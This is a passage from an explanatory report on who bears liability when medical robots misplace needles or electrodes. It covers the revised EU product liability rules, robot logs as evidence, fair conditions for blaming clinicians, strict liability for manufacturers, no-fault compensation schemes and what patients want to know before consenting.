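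### What changes in the European Union

EU law has made producers liable for defective products since 1985, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains. Patients don't have to prove that the producer was careless. But for decades lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product, and patients had to prove that the product was defective and that the defect had harmed them, without much access to the producer's documents.

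The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) addresses both problems. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it makes manufacturers liable for defects that arise after the sale while the product is still under their control, for example through a faulty update or a failure to supply a safety update. If an update to the liver robot had introduced the registration fault, the manufacturer could not defend itself by saying that the robot was sound when it left the factory.

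A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has presented a plausible claim. If the maker fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, describe three further presumptions:

- The product was defective if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.
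- The defect caused the damage if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- The product was defective, or the defect caused the damage, or both, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure and the patient shows that it is likely.

The maker can rebut each of these presumptions. A patient could argue that there was an obvious malfunction if the log shows that the robot reported the needle on target when a scan placed it 8 mm away. She could not argue this if the needle bent in a way the manual listed as possible. The third presumption may help her more, since the directive's preamble gives innovative medical devices and machine learning as examples of the relevant complexity.

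A court can presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules. Once the EU's duty of human oversight applies, a maker that ignored it would therefore be easier to sue.

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, but a correction moved the date by a day, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A robot sold in 2025 therefore stays under the old rules even if it injures someone in 2028, although it may come under the new ones if it is substantially modified later. The directive also extends the final deadline for claims from 10 years to 25 if a wrongly positioned electrode causes harm only slowly.

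The directive doesn't apply directly between a patient and a maker. Each member state has to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. In its late-summer survey, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

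Germany has probably finished since then. Nicolas (2026) wrote in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* on 1 December that the new law would cover apps and AI from 9 December. Austria has not finished. Its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. If a state misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but patients may not get the full benefit of the new presumptions.

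National laws will also differ in ways that could decide the case of the liver robot. Most states with a bill or a law will let a maker escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it released the product, but Finland will not. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the presumption based on technical difficulty, though Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this.

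None of these rules makes it easier to sue the radiologist or the hospital. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, partly by giving injured people access to evidence about high-risk AI. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against European clinicians and hospitals therefore still depend on each country's negligence law.

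### How the robot's log can decide the case

Most of these disputes are mainly about who or what chose the wrong position. The surgeon in the Mississippi case said the robot had switched to another vertebra by itself. A complete log would show whether the software or someone in the room changed the selection. In the case of the needle in the liver, the same kind of record could implicate any of the three defendants.

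| What the log and images show | Who probably has the most to answer for |
|---|---|
| The robot displayed the needle on target, but a new scan shows it 8 mm to the left | The maker, if the registration software failed; the radiologist too, if a usual check would have exposed the error |
| The robot warned that a marker had moved, and the radiologist dismissed the warning | The radiologist |
| The suggestion was right, and the radiologist changed it | The radiologist, unless she had a good reason at the time |
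| A technician entered the wrong needle length | The hospital; perhaps also the maker, if the software accepted an impossible value |
| The software sent the right command, but the arm stopped in the wrong place | The maker, if the part was faulty when sold; the hospital, if it neglected maintenance |

The logged times also matter. If the radiologist pressed "accept" less than a second after the path appeared, the patient's lawyer will argue that the radiologist can't have examined it. The radiologist's lawyer could reply that she had already studied the path at the planning stage, which the log should also show.

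The patient usually holds none of these records. The hospital keeps the scans and notes, while the detailed log may be on the robot or the maker's servers, in a format only the maker can read. Guzman and colleagues note that many questions remain about who owns surgical video and instrument data. They also find it unclear who is responsible when one company makes the device and another writes its software, so the patient may not know which company to ask.

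In the United States, a patient can normally demand such records after suing, but Ralph's case shows that they can be hard to get beforehand. European courts will be able to order a maker to present its evidence in an understandable form. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft would let courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's would not require new material.

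Raw records also need someone to explain them. In the trial over Taylor's surgery, his widow tried to introduce a list of 233 robotic operations at Harrison, with notes on complications. The judge excluded it, partly because no expert was there to tell the jury which complications were serious or whether the operations were comparable. A file of several thousand suggestions and overrides could be excluded for the same reason.

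Before anyone is injured, hospitals can negotiate a purchase contract that gives them a readable copy of every robot log and requires the maker to keep its own copy for as long as patients can sue. After an injury, staff should save the log and the images before anyone restarts the robot or updates its software, since either could erase the evidence.

Even a complete log can't reveal an undetected registration error, because it records only where the software calculated the needle to be. Without an independent confirmation image, the jury would see a record of an accurate insertion, with no apparent error by the radiologist or the robot.

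## Whether the clinician should bear the responsibility

A log may show who approved a path, but not whether that person deserves the blame. After an injury, someone has to explain to the patient what happened, and someone has to pay for the harm. These can be different parties, and neither has to be at fault. For example, a surgeon can owe the patient an explanation for a registration error that the surgeon could not have detected, while the robot's maker pays.

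### The case for the clinician

The clinician is usually the only possible defendant who has met the patient. She explained the procedure and obtained consent. She could refuse each movement the robot proposed, and she checked the final image before deciding to leave the needle where it was. The engineers who wrote the software don't know whether the patient takes blood thinners or fears a stroke more than a tremor.

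Naming one person as responsible also stops everyone from blaming someone else and gives that person a strong reason to check the robot's work. Leivaditis and colleagues argue that surgeons can't delegate certain duties to software, including judging whether its advice suits the patient, recognizing unsafe advice and explaining the decision.

In one survey, 66.0% of the US public and 57.3% of physicians held the clinician responsible for an error made with AI. Respondents could evidently name more than one party, because 43.8% of the physicians and 32.9% of the public also held the software vendor liable. The survey shows whom people expect to answer for an error, which may not be whom it is fair to blame.

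### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that human operators can take the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had jammed open and was draining the cooling water, but the control room had no direct display of the water level. The operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored earlier faults and the designers had left out the display the operators needed.

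In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. A pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. Its angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

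Elish also gives a medical example in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that it had delivered no dose, so technicians repeated the treatment. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

A needle that cuts an artery is more like the Air France crash, because the harm appears at once, while the clinician is holding the needle or standing beside the robot. A software fault may take months to find. But Elish chose a few famous accidents and did not measure how often operators are blamed unfairly. The operators at Three Mile Island and the Air France pilots did make serious mistakes. People also don't always blame only the nearest person, since both patients who allegedly had strokes after surgery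 with TruDi sued companies.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They fear that clinicians will absorb unwanted liability as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat from a machine. A doctor using software that recommends diabetes treatment may not know that it is less accurate for some ethnic groups, yet guidance from England's health service leaves the final decision to a professional. The doctor's employer often pays the compensation, but usually only after the doctor is found to be at fault.

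Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians involved in a serious error sometimes develop depression or post-traumatic stress, and that learning from the error can help them cope. But if nobody can explain why the software was wrong, the clinician may learn only to stop using it.

Clinicians' responsibility for using a device should depend more on whether they can check the result than on whether they understand everything inside it. Full understanding would be too much to demand, since surgeons rely on CT scanners without knowing how the computer reconstructs the image.

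### Three conditions for fair blame

It seems fair to blame a clinician for following a wrong suggestion only if she could have known it was wrong, had the time and means to act, and had a real choice to refuse. The Therac-25 technicians could not have known about the overdose because their screen did not show it. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but, according to Elish, lacked the information and authority to correct it.

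The table applies the conditions to three people who might be guiding an instrument.

| Clinician | Could she know? | Did she have time and means? | Could she really refuse? | When blame is fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon turning knobs between scans | Usually, if the next scan shows the error growing; not if the target has moved since the last full scan | Yes, while the instrument is outside the brain | Yes, by scanning again or abandoning the path | She continued although the error did not shrink as predicted |
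| Physician approving a computed path on a screen | Yes for a visible vessel; often not for a registration error | Usually, if the robot waits | Only if she can change the path, work by hand or postpone | She skipped a usual check or overlooked an obvious vessel |
| Supervisor watching a robot move | Only if the video or an alarm reveals the fault in time | Often not: the experimental kidney robot allows about 3 seconds while cutting and far less when it moves faster | In principle, but stopping halfway may also cause harm | She ignored an alarm or stopped watching |

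Both the surgeon who operates the controls and the supervisor are in the loop, but the surgeon is the easiest to hold responsible and the supervisor the hardest. Leivaditis and colleagues think the most important safety question for a robot that acts by itself is whether a human can recognize a failure, interrupt the robot and rescue the patient before the harm is irreversible. If not, the supervisor is there mainly to take the blame for harm they could not prevent.

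A clinician could abuse the first condition by avoiding checks and then pleading ignorance, so she should be judged by what she would have known if she had made the usual checks. Similarly, a supervisor who had only 3 seconds to react may still be at fault if she chose the robot's speed or agreed to supervise two procedures at once.

A clinician's responsibility for an error should depend on whether reasonable care would have exposed it, rather than on how common the error is. Surgeons in the overlay experiment accepted about six in ten wrong suggestions, so most clinicians may make the same mistake, and it seems harsh to single out one of them. But a common mistake can still be careless, as speeding is. Reasonable care includes looking along a path for vessels, but not detecting a 3 mm registration error by eye, which is impossible.

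The third condition is easy to overlook because the screen always offers a "refuse" button. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department whose hospital has told her to use a program that diagnoses chest pain better than the average specialist. The program gives the wrong diagnosis, and she follows it. They suggest that overruling the program would feel like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone.

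A trainee using a needle robot could also lack a real choice to refuse its advice, especially if she has never done the procedure by hand or fears being sued for refusing good advice. Clinicians can freely refuse only if the hospital keeps another way of doing the procedure available and accepts the delay.

### Dividing responsibility by function

One reform would make each party responsible for the part it controls. Under the scheme Leivaditis and colleagues propose, surgeons judge the system's advice and intervene when it is unsafe. Makers are responsible for design, validation, warnings and updates. Hospitals choose the system, test it locally, train staff and investigate incidents. Regulators authorize the system and monitor it after sale.

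Sharing responsibility has support in both the United States and Britain. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association wants to divide liability among physicians, developers and health systems. The association also objects to vendors' indemnification clauses, which can shift the cost of a claim from one party to another. In Britain, a national commission on healthcare AI reported in September 2026. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (Taylor, 2026) says that England's safety investigator supports sharing responsibility among developers, providers, regulators and professionals. *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (MHRA, 2026) states that the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in October.

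The main drawback of sharing responsibility is that it can leave nobody responsible. If a technician types in the wrong needle length and neither the software nor the radiologist catches it, the technician, the radiologist and the software's maker can each blame the other two. Hospitals can reduce this problem by naming, before the procedure, who is responsible for each check. For example, the technician enters the length, a second person checks it against the packaging, and the maker ensures that the software rejects impossible values.

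Separate checks can miss errors that add up, such as a registration fault and a bent needle that together bring the tip to an artery. Someone has to be responsible for their combined effect, and the clinician who examines the final image is the natural choice, provided the image shows both the needle and the target.

### Making the maker pay for hidden errors

Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) urges Britain to treat AI systems as products subject to strict liability, as the revised EU directive does. The organization defends doctors against claims and would benefit if more claims went to developers. But its argument is strong for errors that clinicians can't check. A maker can test its registration software on thousands of scans and correct a fault in every robot, whereas a surgeon sees one patient at a time.

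The gap in British law may also be smaller for robots than for other medical AI. Lawton and colleagues explain that the current rules appear to exclude software supplied without hardware, but a needle robot includes hardware. Proving a defect would still be difficult.

Holm and colleagues point out that a wrong output doesn't necessarily mean a program is defective. Suppose two diagnostic programs are each right for 97 patients in 100. They may be wrong about different patients, so a patient misdiagnosed by one can't prove a defect by showing that the other would have been right. A patient injured by a robot faces the same difficulty if the needle missed its target by no more than the maker's stated margin of error.

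Makers could also respond by adding warnings and confirmation boxes and then arguing that the clinician should have caught the error. To prevent this, the law could hold the clinician responsible for a check only if the maker had shown in tests that clinicians using it catch most errors. Makers might pass the cost of testing and insurance on to hospitals. Medical Protection expects clearer liability to speed up adoption, but offers no measurements to support this.

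Fotheringham and Smith (2024), in *Accidental injustice*, propose insurance that pools the risk between clinicians and developers, because they expect courts in England and Wales to hold clinicians solely negligent for harm from software defects. Patients would then have less need to work out whose insurer should pay. But premiums would have to reflect each maker's record, because charging careful and careless makers the same amount would do little to encourage safer robots.

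Lawton and colleagues would change the law and also redesign the software to inform clinicians instead of telling them what to do. A needle robot could show three possible paths, with the distance from each to the nearest vessel, and let the physician choose. This would give her a more meaningful decision, but it wouldn't protect her from a registration error.

### Paying patients without finding fault

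A no-fault scheme would compensate patients without a lawsuit. Holm and colleagues propose asking only whether the outcome was unexpected and whether it harmed the patient. The patient with the cut artery would not have to prove which was to blame: the registration, the needle or the radiologist. Their proposal covers software that advises clinicians and excludes robots under AI control, but a patient injured by a robot has at least as much trouble finding the cause.

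New Zealand has had a compensation scheme for personal injuries since 1974. From 1992 patients had to show a medical error, but a reform in 2005 removed this requirement, which gave more patients access to compensation and raised the cost. Patients can't sue for damages, but they receive payment if the injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of treatment, given their health at the time.

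The usual objection to a no-fault scheme is its cost. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 patients are injured and 10 of them each win £200,000 in court, with legal costs of a further £100,000 per case, for a total of £3 million. A no-fault scheme that paid £200,000 to 60 of the 100 would cost £12 million, even with no legal or administrative costs. To stay within £3 million, it could pay each of the 60 only £50,000, so more patients would receive something, but those who would have won in court would receive much less.

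The scheme would also need a definition of an unexpected outcome. Bleeding is a known risk of liver biopsy, so the patient and the scheme's administrators could disagree about whether a cut artery counts. An electrode 2 mm off target raises a different question, because the patient may have lost only some of the benefit of treatment.

Critics add that clinicians and makers may take less care if nobody has to prove fault. Supporters reply that staff report errors more readily when they don't fear a lawsuit, which would be valuable for robots because some faults show up only across many patients. Holm and colleagues suggest that the fund could recover money from makers whose design or manufacturing caused the harm, and that patients could still sue over a clinician's clear negligence. This would preserve some deterrence, but the fund would then face the technical disputes that the scheme spares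 patients.

For hidden errors, a no-fault fund that can recover its costs from manufacturers seems the fairest of these proposals to patients, but also the hardest to introduce. Holding manufacturers liable for what clinicians can't check is a smaller change. Under either proposal, a clinician who ignored a visible vessel should still be held responsible.

### What patients want, and what to tell them

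For *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Of these, 56% were quite or extremely willing to have an operation in which a robot did some of the work without the surgeon's direct control. The share was 43% if the robot controlled the instruments (46% in the paper's abstract) and 14% if it controlled decisions that could leave them disabled.

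All of them expected the surgeon to be in the room. Some feared that surgeons would come to depend on robots and be unable to finish an operation by hand, while others hoped that a robot would make up for a surgeon's tiredness.

With 50 participants, the true share of willing patients could be anywhere from about 42% to 69%. The participants came from one hospital, fewer than one in ten of those approached took part, and the interviewers described the benefits of such robots before asking the question, which was hypothetical. The difference between 43% and 14% is more informative than either figure because the same people answered both questions. They were more comfortable with a robot that moves instruments than with one that makes serious decisions.

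The study also asked what patients would need to know before consenting. The right-hand column applies some of their answers to a needle robot.

| What patients wanted to know | Share | What the clinician could explain |
|---|---|---|
| How the team will use the robot | 98% | Who chooses the path, who pushes the needle and when the robot waits for approval |
| The risk of unexpected complications | 88% | How often needles miss at this hospital, and what a miss could injure |
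| The team's experience | 86% | How many procedures the clinician has done with the robot and by hand |
| Evidence that the robot works | 78% | Whether the evidence comes from patients, animals or artificial tissue |
| How the surgeon will deal with a failure | 74% | Whether the team would continue by hand, postpone or operate |
| Alternatives to the robot | 74% | The risks of doing the same procedure without it |

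Leivaditis and colleagues think the explanation should be more detailed the more the software influences treatment. Background software that sharpens an image may not need a separate discussion, but a robot that chooses a path through the brain does. *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* similarly reports that people are open to AI in their care if it is safe, humans oversee it and they know when it is in use.

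Consent doesn't make the patient responsible for a wrong position. Someone who accepts that a needle may bend has not agreed to let the team skip the scan that would show it. A clinician also shouldn't promise to catch the robot's mistakes if nobody has measured how often clinicians catch them. She can say which checks she will make and which errors those checks could miss.
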